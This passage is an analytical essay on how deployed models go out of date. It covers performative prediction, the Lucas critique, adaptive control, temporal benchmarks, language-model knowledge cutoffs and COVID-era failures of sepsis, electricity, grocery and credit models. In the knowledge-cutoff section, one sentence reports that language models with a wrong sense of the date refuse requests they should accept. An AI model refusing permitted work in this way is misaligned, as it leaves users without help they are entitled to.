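If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the outcome is 1 when the parameter is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A traffic app could produce a similar cycle. The app predicts a jam, so drivers avoid the road and traffic clears. After retraining on the clear road, the app predicts no jam and the drivers return.

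This matters for lending because lenders often approve everyone whose score passes a cut-off. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that acting on a cut-off makes D(θ) discontinuous, so a stable model may not exist. Where the response is continuous but stronger than the 2020 theorem allows, a stable model exists, but recent work shows that finding one is PPAD-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method. Another recent result avoids this difficulty by choosing at random among a sequence of models. This is approximately stable, however the population responds, if the sequence's average loss is close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

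Neural networks do not generally meet the first condition, because their loss is not strongly convex in the weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats the data distribution as depending on the model's predictions instead of its weights. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that retraining on combined data from the last two deployments can guarantee convergence in cases where using only the latest does not.

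Retraining until the parameters settle can still produce a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when the population's response is weak. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem, with ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, in which retraining reliably converges to the model with the highest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data its own use produces.

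The original theory also excludes drift from outside causes. Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution. A bank in a recession violates this assumption, because its default rate depends on the economy as well as on the interest rates it sets. If both change in the same month, the bank cannot tell from the default rate alone how much each contributed.

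### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, the economist Robert Lucas (1976) had already identified this problem in the large statistical models of whole economies that governments used to compare policies. Analysts estimated a model's parameters from past data and then simulated a new policy with those parameters unchanged. Lucas objected that the parameters summarise decisions by people and firms, and that these decisions depend on which policies people expect. A new policy changes those expectations and therefore the parameters.

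Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In his model, firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each firm partly mistakes general inflation for higher demand for its own product. Suppose firms expect 2% inflation, and each percentage point above that raises output by half a percent. Years with 4% inflation then have output 1% above trend, and the records show a stable trade-off. A government that relies on this trade-off and keeps inflation at 4% will get the extra output only until firms expect 4%. Output then returns to trend, but inflation stays at 4%.

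Such errors can be large. Lucas examined an earlier estimate of how much a tax credit increases investment, which had implicitly treated the credit as permanent. Firms have more reason to invest at once if they expect the credit to end. For a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one, he calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large, although he thought a more realistic treatment of delays would lower the figure somewhat.

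Lucas also explained that the models could still forecast well because forecasters kept refitting them and gave more weight to recent data, much as a team retrains a learned controller. Refitting tracked what he called "parameter drift" and worked well over short periods, but it did not reliably predict the effects of a new policy. Similarly, a lender's model that accurately predicts next month's defaults under the current rules may predict defaults poorly under new ones.

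Lucas proposed instead to estimate how the parameters vary with the policy rule. This requires data from past rule changes, and people must know the rule and respond to it in a stable way. He therefore expected better forecasts for policies that governments announce and explain. He acknowledged that some drift has other causes, such as new technology. His argument also does not show how large the policy effect is in a particular case, and Keynesian economists later disputed how much of the 1970s combination of inflation and unemployment the argument could explain.

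### Persistent excitation

A controller can have complete, immediate feedback and still be unable to learn how its process has changed. Engineers studied this problem in adaptive control, where a controller estimates the parameters of its process while running it. For the estimates to converge, the data must be persistently exciting, meaning that they keep varying in enough independent ways to separate the effects of the parameters.

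A heated room shows the problem. Suppose that its temperature changes each hour according to

T_next = T + bu − a(T − T_outside)

where u is the heating power in kilowatts, b is the temperature rise that each kilowatt produces in an hour, and a is the rate of heat loss. It is 0 degrees outside, and the controller holds the room at exactly 20 degrees with a constant 1 kilowatt. These readings fit a = 0.1 and b = 2, since the room gains and loses 2 degrees an hour. They fit a = 0.2 and b = 4 equally well. The data reveal only the ratio of a to b, however long the controller records them.

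Now suppose the owner removes heavy stock that had stored much of the heat. If this halves the room's heat capacity, both a and b double, but the steady readings stay the same, so the controller does not detect the change until someone asks for 22 degrees. It then supplies 2 kilowatts for an hour, as its old model requires, and the room reaches 24 degrees.

*Online Identification of Time-Varying Systems Using Excitation Sets and Change Point Detection* (2024) proves a general version of this result. The data are not persistently exciting if the measured quantities depend continuously on the inputs and outputs, and the inputs and outputs settle at an equilibrium where those quantities no longer vary independently. One example is an epidemic model in which infections settle at 1 − γ/β of the population, where β is now the infection rate and γ the recovery rate. Doubling both rates does not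 change that level.

Good regulation can therefore deprive a controller of the information it needs to update its process model. *Forward-looking persistent excitation in model predictive control* (2020) describes this conflict between regulation, which favours a steady state, and identification, which requires the system to move. A controller can sometimes perform well without the missing information. *Composite Learning Adaptive Control under Non-Persistent Partial Excitation* (2024) proves for one type of adaptive controller that errors in directions the data have not explored during a given period do not affect stability or control performance in that period. The heating controller, too, performed perfectly until its target changed.

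The usual remedy is to add a small deliberate disturbance, such as varying the heat by a few hundred watts, and observe the response. This makes control less accurate and takes more control effort. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) proposes reducing the disturbance as the parameter estimates converge, but no faster. That saves effort if the parameters stay constant. If the process drifts, the controller has to keep probing or start again from time to time.

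A lender can probe by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it makes 200 such loans of 5,000 each, and 10% default with nothing recovered, it loses 100,000 in principal and learns the default rate to within about four percentage points. It must repeat this to keep the estimate current. Employers can do something similar, and *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) studies a résumé-screening algorithm that selects some candidates partly to learn about them. A court has much less freedom to release defendants at random.

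Existing differences between decision-makers can sometimes replace a deliberate experiment. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one person might accept a case that another would refuse. If cases reach loan officers more or less at random, the lender can observe outcomes for applicants whom the more lenient officers approved but stricter ones would have refused. It still learns nothing about applicants whom every officer would refuse. A lender that replaces all its officers with one model loses this variation unless it adds some of its own.

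## Tests of models on data later than their training data

Researchers can use past data to measure how a model's performance changes as its training data gets older. They train the model on records up to a chosen date and test it on successive later periods whose outcomes are already known. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), for example, sets the training cutoff at the end of 2009 and tests on the loans issued in each year from 2010 to 2018. Ignoring the label delay in such a test gives the model an unrealistic advantage, because it trains on outcomes that a real lender would not yet have had.

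Developers more often split their records at random, training on most of them and testing on the rest. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) explains that this gives a fair estimate only if future cases come from the same distribution. With records from 2010 to 2019, a random tenth contains cases from every year, so the model is tested on years it has already trained on, and the score doesn't measure how well it would do in 2020. A random split can also favour the wrong model. *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2022) cites a study of wound healing in which combining several models seemed to help when the researchers split the data by patient, but not when they split it by date.

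A lower score in later years does not prove that a model is outdated, because the later cases may simply be harder. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out that the usual scores cannot separate the two explanations. Thomas and colleagues separate them by training a second model on the test year itself. If L(s, t) is the error in year t of a model trained on year s, the part due to age is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

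Suppose a model trained on 2010 data has an error rate of 12% on other cases from 2010 and 20% on cases from 2018. A model trained on 2018 data has an error rate of 15% on the same 2018 cases. The older training data then accounts for five points of the eight-percentage-point increase, and harder cases account for the other three. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2023) uses a similar baseline, a model trained on data from all periods. Nobody could have deployed such a model during those periods, because its training data includes later cases.

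### Gradual, sudden and seasonal decline

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known test of this kind. They used 32 datasets: delays at 15 US airports, closing prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, and temperature and humidity in Basel. They tried four standard methods (ridge regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) on each dataset, making 128 pairs of dataset and method. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data and tested it after a randomly chosen delay. They then divided its squared error by what it had been at the time of training.

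Models degraded in 91% of the pairings, although Vela and colleagues had chosen datasets without abrupt changes and models that predicted well at first. Some errors rose slowly and occasionally fell again. One neural network stayed accurate for a year and then failed abruptly, while ridge regression on the same data remained accurate throughout. In other cases the typical error barely changed but the spread between good and bad predictions widened, which an average would not show. Some errors rose and fell over a year. For the Basel weather data, this seasonal cycle in error was stronger, with higher peaks, in a neural network trained on only three months of data than in one trained on a full year.

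The 91% figure has limited generality because 26 of the 32 datasets cover airports or stocks. Slight and severe declines are also counted equally.

Vela and colleagues found that some models stayed accurate despite visible drift, while others failed on data that looked steady. These results support the claim that the same drift can badly degrade one model and barely affect another. The paper also concludes that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift, which goes too far. A fixed model's expected error depends only on its weights and on P(x, y), so if the error rises while the weights stay the same, P(x, y) must have changed, perhaps in a relation that a plot of the outcome does not show.

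*Wild-Time*, a benchmark by Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), covers images, text and hospital records. The table shows their results for ordinary training. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for hospital deaths, where they are AUROC × 100. AUROC is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for one who survived, so random guessing would score 50.

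| Task | Held-out cases from the training years | Later cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sex of a student in a yearbook portrait | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use in a satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital (AUROC) | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Subject of a preprint, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 |

The first column shows roughly the scores a developer would have reported after a random split. The average fall is about 11.5 points, or 15% of the starting score, less than the 20% in the paper's abstract. Yao and colleagues also tried 12 other training methods, many designed for changing data, and none did consistently better than ordinary training.

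These figures are not evidence of how common such drops are, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets on which performance dropped substantially. The decline was also not always steady. The portrait models, trained on pictures from before 1970, did better on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s.

To compare how quickly models lose accuracy, Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained different models on the same portraits up to successive dates and tested each one on every period. The most accurate convolutional networks, a type designed for images, scored about 93% on the period they had just been trained on and 79% on later ones. A small, simple network fell only seven points, from 69% to 62%. A team that chose its model by rate of decline alone would therefore have picked the worse one for most purposes. But the convolutional networks'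 lead shrank as the gap in years grew, and on the most distant years every model's accuracy was close to chance.

On preprints, by contrast, most of Holzinger and Colletti's models lost only about three points of AUROC. The task was easier than the one in *Wild-Time*, with seven subjects instead of 172. The models also all included RoBERTa, a language model trained on large amounts of text and released in 2019. A model trained on preprints up to 2005 could therefore draw on language from years later, so the test may understate how much models degrade as they age.

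### Changes in patients and changes in records

A hospital model can go out of date because medicine changes or because the hospital changes its software. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) tested models that predict early deaths, using records from before and after a hospital replaced its record system in 2008. Models that used the raw record items lost accuracy rapidly that year, while those that used clinically meaningful groups of items stayed much more consistent.

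Both kinds of model had the same patients, so the difference came from how the hospital recorded their data. If the old system stored heart rate under one code and the new system under another, a model that depends on the old code loses the measurement even if the patient's heart rate is the same. Leveson's remark about the measuring channel applies here, since the link between heart rate and death had not changed. An earlier study, *Rethinking clinical prediction* (2018), found that training on the previous year alone did not prevent the drop in performance. Models kept their performance through the change only when they used the grouped items and trained on all earlier years.

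*Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) measures the two causes separately when a hospital begins to run a model on live data. Let A be the model's performance. The total loss is then

A(archive, 2019–20) − A(live, 2020–21) = [A(archive, 2019–20) − A(archive, 2020–21)] + [A(archive, 2020–21) − A(live, 2020–21)]

The first bracket is the effect of time. The second compares data from the same period as it later appears in the hospital's research archive and as the live feed delivered it. A test that uses only archived data measures only the first bracket.

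The hospital results in *Wild-Time* may mix these causes. The models were trained on diagnosis and treatment codes from admissions up to 2013. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, which uses the same hospital database, reports that the database switched from the ICD-9 coding system to ICD-10 in 2014. Some of the 18-point fall in performance at predicting deaths could therefore come from the new codes. The size of the fall is also imprecise, since results varied by about nine points between repeated training runs.

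It is hard to predict which changes in record-keeping will matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found no resulting shift in the data when two hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which doctors use to diagnose heart attacks. It did find shifts when another hospital changed how many tests of two other kinds it performed.

### Models that lasted

Some models stay useful for a decade. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained a separate model on each year of Hong Kong admissions from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018. Testing on the same patients keeps harder later cases from distorting the comparison. The model trained on 2008 data reached an AUROC of 0.852, less than 0.03 below the 0.878 of the model trained on 2017 data. The best model, trained on 2013 data, reached 0.881.

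Other medical models have also held up. In *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a fertility model trained on treatment cycles from 2019–2022 performed only slightly worse on cycles from 2023–2024. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* tests a suicide-risk score on four successive national surveys of adolescents and rejects both the assumption that models inevitably decay and the assumption that they stay stable. It also cites a suicide-attempt model that held up despite large changes in coding and practice.

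AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. A model that doubled everyone's predicted risk would keep the same AUROC, but a hospital that treats everyone above a fixed risk would treat too many people. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* reports a milder case. In a later group of 152 patients, the model still ranked well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but it overestimated the average risk, and its probabilities were too extreme. These patients resembled the earlier ones on every input, so a monitor that checked only inputs would probably have raised no alarm. Overfitting can also make probabilities too extreme, and if it did so here, the model had this fault from the start.

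### The knowledge cutoff of a language model

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data ends. It puts a date on the model's process model, but that date is only the newest in a large mixture. In the training text of OLMo 2, an open model with a cutoff of December 2023, the year that most often followed the word "In" was 2008 in the first stage of pre-training and 2010 in the second. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted these in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*

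Early tests, summarised by Yao and colleagues, found that language models predicted text from after their training period less well, and that the gap grew with time. Thomas and colleagues later repeated this with better controls. They divided three large collections of web text by year, trained a separate small model on each year, and tested it on all the others. The excess error ΔL was smallest between neighbouring years and grew with distance. It was larger when models were tested on later text than on earlier text, which matters because models are deployed after their training period.

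Part of this change again comes from how the data were collected. In 2017 Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, expanded its coverage, and the number of websites in the collections doubled or tripled, though the web itself had not changed that much in a year.

Thomas and colleagues also tested two current models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, on dated questions. Both did worse at predicting scientific citations on more recent papers, but better on more recent news. The news questions stop in 2020, well before the models appeared, so outdated training data cannot explain the improvement. It may reflect easier questions or more training text about recent years.

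Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, the latest year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all past scores did. Benchmark scores, like training data, become outdated, which matters to developers because the scores are part of their own process model.

A language model also needs today's date, which its weights cannot contain. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked models for the current year and, in a separate test, gave them openings such as "In 2019 there" to see whether the next word was "was" or "will". Across 13 models without further training for conversation, the year at which the tense switched was within 0.85 years of their training cutoff on average.

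The researchers then stated a different current year in the prompt. A version of OLMo 2 that they had trained to use such prompts repeated the stated year correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but it switched tense at the right year for only 1.7% of them. The best of the newer and larger models did so for 53.3%.

The 1.7% exaggerates the practical problem, though the contrast is real. The target years ran from 1900 to 2250, and few users will tell a model that it is 1900. The tense switched at exactly 2029 when the prompt gave that year, but at 2024 when the prompt gave 2041. The experiment also measured verb tense, and a wrong tense is not in itself a harmful decision. Van Adrichem and colleagues do cite one practical consequence of a wrong date, which is that models refuse requests they should accept.

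### Outdated software interfaces

Programming gives a clearer test, because code libraries have dated versions and a program either works with a given version or does not. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an earlier model, solved only 39.9% of 116 problems tied to a particular library version, even with ten attempts at each.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 29 versions of three Python libraries. It compared functions that stayed the same in every version with functions that were added, removed or altered. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on the changing functions, and the gap was widest for the newest versions. Nearness to the knowledge cutoff did not explain this. Letting several of the models reason at length raised their scores, but the gap still widened at the same rate.

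Stating the required version in the prompt did not improve results, which suggests that the models had not learned which facts belonged to which version. A later cutoff adds new examples to the training data without removing the old ones. Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it.

Adding a description of the function raised scores by 10 to 20 points. This is weaker evidence that documentation helps than it appears, because the description also told the model which function the task required. Outdated knowledge was clearest when models had to list a function's parameters from memory, where typically 6 to 14% of their answers were correct for a different version.

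### What search and retrieval repair

Search engines and retrieval systems add current documents to a model's prompt. In control terms, they add to the fast loop, as last month's price change did for the house-buying program. This works well for facts about the current state, such as who holds an office or which version of a library is the latest. It helps less when using the new information requires the model to depart from a pattern strongly reinforced in training.

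In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to Python libraries, all from after December 2023. They told the models about each change and asked for a program that used it. With only a short description of the change, 74.6% of the programs adopted it at least in part, and 42.6% of those ran. With full documentation, 66.4% ran. Instructing the models to check the result against the documentation helped further.

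The models were mostly small and are now old, so current ones would probably do better. Among the programs that did not adopt a change, 42.1% left out the new interface and 16.4% used the old one, so habit was not the main cause of failure. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) reports more favourable results for retrieval. It scored programs first with deprecated functions (those due for removal) counted as errors and then with them allowed. Allowing them raised the score by only 3.7 points for a system with retrieval, compared with 29.3 points for one that relied on a memory component.

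Cipollone and colleagues note that a programming agent looks up documentation only when something indicates a gap in its knowledge. An outdated call that still runs produces no error message, so nothing prompts a search. A developer can make the agent search every time, which slows it somewhat, but must then decide in advance what it should search for.

### From test scores to harm

Nobody acts on the predictions in a replay, so the fall in AUROC from 91 to 73 in *Wild-Time* does not show whether any patient received worse treatment. The decline might do little harm if the doctor already knows that the patient is dying, or stopped trusting the score months earlier. But even a small decline could be dangerous if a hospital had cut its night staff because the score once worked well. If the predictions are performative, using the model would also have changed some of the recorded outcomes.

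The programming tests give models no way to compensate for outdated knowledge. Cipollone and colleagues allowed the models one attempt, with no tools and no chance to run the code, in order to measure what the weights contained. A programmer who runs the resulting code will soon find a call to a function that no longer exists, but may never notice a call that still runs and now does something slightly different.

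## Deployed models during the COVID-19 pandemic

In spring 2020, conditions in hospitals, shops and power grids changed within weeks, while many of the models in use there kept the weights they had learned earlier. The pandemic was therefore a natural experiment on outdated process models, and unlike a replay of old records, it involved people who were acting on the predictions. The results are hard to interpret because patients, treatments, staffing and record-keeping all changed together, and because much of the evidence is alert counts and survey answers instead of measured errors.

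### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model is part of a widely used American medical records system. It gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 for their chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within the next six hours. Each hospital chooses the score at which the software alerts staff.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected these scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the hospitals' records by the week of the first COVID-19 case and applied an alert threshold of 6 at every hospital, with at most one alert per patient per day.

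Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts. The number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%, so the share of patients with an alert went from 9% to 21%. One week after the first case, there were 911 alerts a day, slightly fewer than before, and after two weeks there were 1,042. The share reached 23% in the fourth week and stayed there in the fifth, the last week the study covers.

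Some of this increase arose because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many patients who were unlikely to set off an alert. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set one off, the original 953 alerts a day would have come from 6,634 patients, a share of 14%. The cancellations can therefore explain at most about five of the 11 percentage points. The additional 410 alerts a day came from patients who were new, sicker or scored differently.

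Those alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues note that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Suppose 9 in 100 patients had an alert before the pandemic and 3 of those alerts were correct, while 21 in 100 had one after it began and 7 were correct. The share of patients with alerts would have more than doubled, but one alert in three would be correct in both periods, which would be a covariate shift. If all 12 additional alerts were false, the same alert counts would suggest concept drift. Wong and colleagues did not compare alerts with diagnoses, so their data do not show which occurred.

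Changes in what hospitals recorded could also have raised the scores. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers gave it only data from before patients received treatments or tests. This suggests that the score depends heavily on what doctors have already decided to do. If a hospital began ordering a standard set of tests for everyone with suspected COVID-19, scores might have risen without any change in the patients. Nobody has shown that this happened in the 24 hospitals, but it is plausible for models that use test orders as inputs.

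### How one hospital switched the model off

The University of Michigan, one of the four health systems, paused the alerts in April 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the model was producing spurious alerts because the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is an example of concept drift. A fever that would have pointed to a bacterial infection in 2019 was now more likely to come from a virus.

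This diagnosis is worded more strongly than the evidence supports. Finlayson and colleagues give no count of false alerts, and they mention changes in patients' demographic characteristics, which would be a covariate shift. Karandeep Singh, who heads the university's clinical AI committee, co-wrote both their letter and the study of 24 hospitals. In an interview with Piatek for *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, he gave sicker patients as one reason for the increase and a loss of accuracy as another possible reason.

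In control terms, the committee was the controller and the alerting system was the controlled process. Nurses provided the feedback by reporting that the number of alerts felt "untenable". The committee gave the command to pause the alerts three to four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 patient. On average across the 24 hospitals, alerts rose above their earlier level only in the second week, so the committee probably acted within a week or two of the first visible increase.

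The committee acted quickly, and it could hardly have waited for proof. Singh explains in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain of sepsis only after the fact. The nurses' reports came sooner because they were about workload. But such feedback works only when a model alerts too often. If the pandemic had made the model miss patients, nurses would have received fewer alerts and had no reason to complain.

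The committee also could not tell from the number of alerts whether they were correct. If many were, the pause was an unsafe control action, because it withheld warnings while hospitals were full of very sick people. The pause was still reasonable to defend. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are scarce, and that hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections.

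The Epic sepsis model had serious weaknesses before COVID-19. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes an evaluation of almost 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and often gave false alarms. The article presents these results as an example of dataset shift, but they predate the pandemic, so it cannot have caused them. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a later study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The first wave left hospitals with sicker patients on average, so it may have moved all of them towards the conditions in which the model performs worst. This is an inference from differences between hospitals, because the study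 did not follow the same hospital through the change.

### Electricity demand in France

Electricity companies quickly find out how far off their forecasts were, because meters record actual demand every half hour. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) measured how the lockdown affected the type of model that their employer, the utility EDF, mainly uses for forecasting. The model adds up separate effects for the day of the week, the time of year, the temperature, and demand one day and one week earlier. They trained it on data from 2012 to August 2019.

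From September 2019 to mid-March 2020, the model's forecasts were wrong by 1.39% on average. In the first month of lockdown, the error rose to 4.83%, mostly because the model predicted too much demand. Experts at the company had to correct forecasts by hand.

This was largely concept drift. The lockdown did not affect the calendar and temperature inputs, but a mild Tuesday with the usual inputs now had a demand curve like a Saturday's. Only the earlier-demand input changed, and it helped only partly, because the model had also learned how demand normally changes from one day to the next. When Obst and colleagues refitted the model, only the coefficients on earlier demand changed noticeably. Monday's fell the most because demand no longer jumped as usual after the weekend. Nothing in the study suggests that the metering changed.

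One repair kept the shape of each learned effect and adjusted only its size. Let f be the values of the learned effects for a given half hour and θ the multipliers on them, so that the forecast is ŷ = θᵀf. After observing the actual demand y, a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, updates the multipliers:

θ_new = θ + K(y − ŷ), where K = Pf / (fᵀPf + σ²)

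Here P is the filter's uncertainty about the multipliers and σ² is the variance of the noise in demand. After years of stable data P is small, so the filter treats even a large error as noise. For a single multiplier with f = 1 and P a hundredth of σ², K is about 0.01, so the filter corrects about 1% of each error. Obst and colleagues added σ² to P at the start of lockdown. In this example, that raises K to about 0.5, so the filter corrects about half of the next error.

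The table gives the average percentage errors.

| Method | 1 Sept 2019 – 15 March 2020 | 16 March – 15 April 2020 | 16 April – 7 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Kalman filter that assumes constant multipliers | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
| Same filter with uncertainty added at lockdown | – | 2.79 | 1.59 |
| Original model with adjustments learned from Italy | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
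| Weighted combination of 12 forecasts | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

The ordinary filter made almost no difference in the first month, although it received new outcomes every day. It improved once the researchers adjusted it to reflect that the old relations had become doubtful, which they knew from the news rather than from the data. Another version, designed for multipliers that keep changing, reached 3.66% in the first month without that adjustment.

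Italy had locked down a week earlier, so Obst and colleagues also tried transferring the changes in Italian demand to the French model. On the first two days of the French lockdown, this reduced the typical error from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. But Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, so from mid-April the adjusted model had nearly twice the error of the original.

Combining 12 forecasts, including one that treated every day as a Saturday, gave the best result in the first month. The Saturday forecast was poor by itself, with an error of 6.09%, but it predicted too little demand while the others predicted too much. Even the combination had about twice its pre-lockdown error. The researchers ran these tests on past data, knowing when the lockdown began, and used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so a live system would probably have done somewhat worse.

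### Items on supermarket shelves

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, predicts whether an item will be on the shelf when a shopper reaches the store. Shoppers mark each item as found or not found, so the company learns soon after each order whether its predictions were right. Vanian (2020) reports in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that, from mid-March 2020, a measure of how many items shoppers found fell from 93% to 61%.

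Instacart's engineers began training the model on up to ten days of data instead of several weeks, and updating its predictions every hour instead of every three hours. The training data was more recent but there was less of it, which is the trade-off behind Ben-David and colleagues' weight α. By June the measure was at about 85%. Progressive Grocer's *Instacart Has Algorithms for Avocados* later reported that it was back above 90%.

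Two kinds of drift probably occurred. Customers ordered more toilet paper, eggs and hand sanitiser, so the mix of items changed, which is a covariate shift. Panic buying and supply problems also made a given item at a given store less likely to be in stock, which is concept drift. The recorded outcomes may have changed too, because Instacart took on hundreds of thousands of new shoppers, and a newcomer who looks in the wrong aisle may mark an item as missing when it is there.

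The recovery is limited evidence that retraining helped, because the share of items found also depends on what the app offers. Suppose it lists 80 items that each have a 95% chance of being in stock and 20 that each have a 50% chance. If customers order all of them equally often, shoppers find 86% of the items ordered. If the app hides the 20 doubtful items, shoppers find 95% with the same model. Instacart explains in a later blog post that it adjusts the thresholds for listing items in a crisis, since its models need many observations before they adapt. VentureBeat's *How Instacart remade its systems* reports that retailers also limited how many of an item a customer could order. The figures therefore measure the recovery of the whole service, not just the model.

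### What banks told their regulator

The Bank of England surveyed banks and insurers about machine learning in August 2020. In *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) analyse the answers from 26 banks, 17 British and nine foreign, which held about 88% of all UK bank assets. They left out the six insurers because that sample was too small. Around 35% of the banks, or about nine, reported that the pandemic had harmed their models' performance.

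The survey cannot show which types of model performed worse, because its questionnaire listed "model performance" as a single item, alongside items such as hiring and data supply, and did not separate credit, fraud and customer-service models. Bholat and colleagues think the likely cause was a large change in economic conditions, including higher unemployment and mortgage forbearance, which also required banks to recalibrate traditional models. That explanation suggests credit models were affected, but it is the researchers' interpretation, and the banks did not report it.

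High unemployment and forbearance would affect a credit model differently. High unemployment is a covariate shift because it gives the model unusual inputs. Forbearance, in which a lender lets a borrower postpone payments, changes the expected outcome, because someone who loses a job may no longer miss a payment. It also affects the records, since a lender that counts missed payments would see few problems during forbearance, even among borrowers who could not afford to resume paying.

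Self-reporting also limits the result. Banks answered voluntarily and received the questions through their supervisors, which gave them some reason to play down faults. The figure also counts banks rather than models, so a bank with one slightly worse model counts as much as a bank with dozens of bad ones. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) acknowledges that the answers only distinguish small effects from large ones.

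The other 65% did not necessarily have sound models either, because five months into the pandemic many loans had not had time to default. The Bank of England called for more continuous monitoring in place of one-off validation. This should help with models for fraud or customer enquiries, but it cannot shorten the time it takes to learn whether a loan will be repaid.

### After the first wave

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model to estimate each patient's risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. Its developers trained it on data from 2016, and the agency began using it in January 2019. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the original coefficients to the records of more than five million veterans in each year from 2016 to 2020. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores,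 the share who were then admitted or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The researchers estimate that this drop meant about 18,000 more false positives.

The model identified high-risk patients about as well as before. In both 2016 and 2020, the top tenth by predicted risk contained roughly 48% of the veterans who were later admitted or died. But the share of all veterans with one of these outcomes fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Because the health service always flags a tenth of its patients, fewer outcomes mean more false positives. This also fits the finding that the decline was no smaller when Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs that had shifted most or had the strongest effects.

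The published analysis associates the decline mainly with the pandemic, but the timing only partly supports this. The share of flagged patients who were admitted or died was about 18% for the December 2018 scores and 15.7% for the December 2019 scores, whose 90-day outcomes ran only to March 2020. COVID-19 could have affected only the last weeks of that period, so more than half of the total fall probably has another cause. The health service might have prevented some admissions by acting on the scores, or changed how it recorded admissions. The published comparison of the years before the pandemic stops at the 2018 scores, so it does not include this fall.

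Some models held up well. From October 2021 to September 2022, *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a hospital's tool for deciding which patients need a blood culture. The tool's average AUROC was 0.78, within the range of 0.75 to 0.81 from earlier validations, and its probabilities remained well calibrated. The patients included 328 with COVID-19, which was absent from the training data. The study began well over a year into the pandemic, so it does not show how the tool would have performed in April 2020.

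Whether an outdated model recovers after an emergency depends on how much of the old pattern returns. Without retraining, the original French electricity model's error fell from 4.83% to 3.12%, still more than twice its error before lockdown. *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* tested a model trained on pre-pandemic arrivals on about a year of later arrivals, up to December 2022. Its errors were considerably larger than before. There was too little new data to train a replacement for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from outdated training and how much from a year that was harder to predict.

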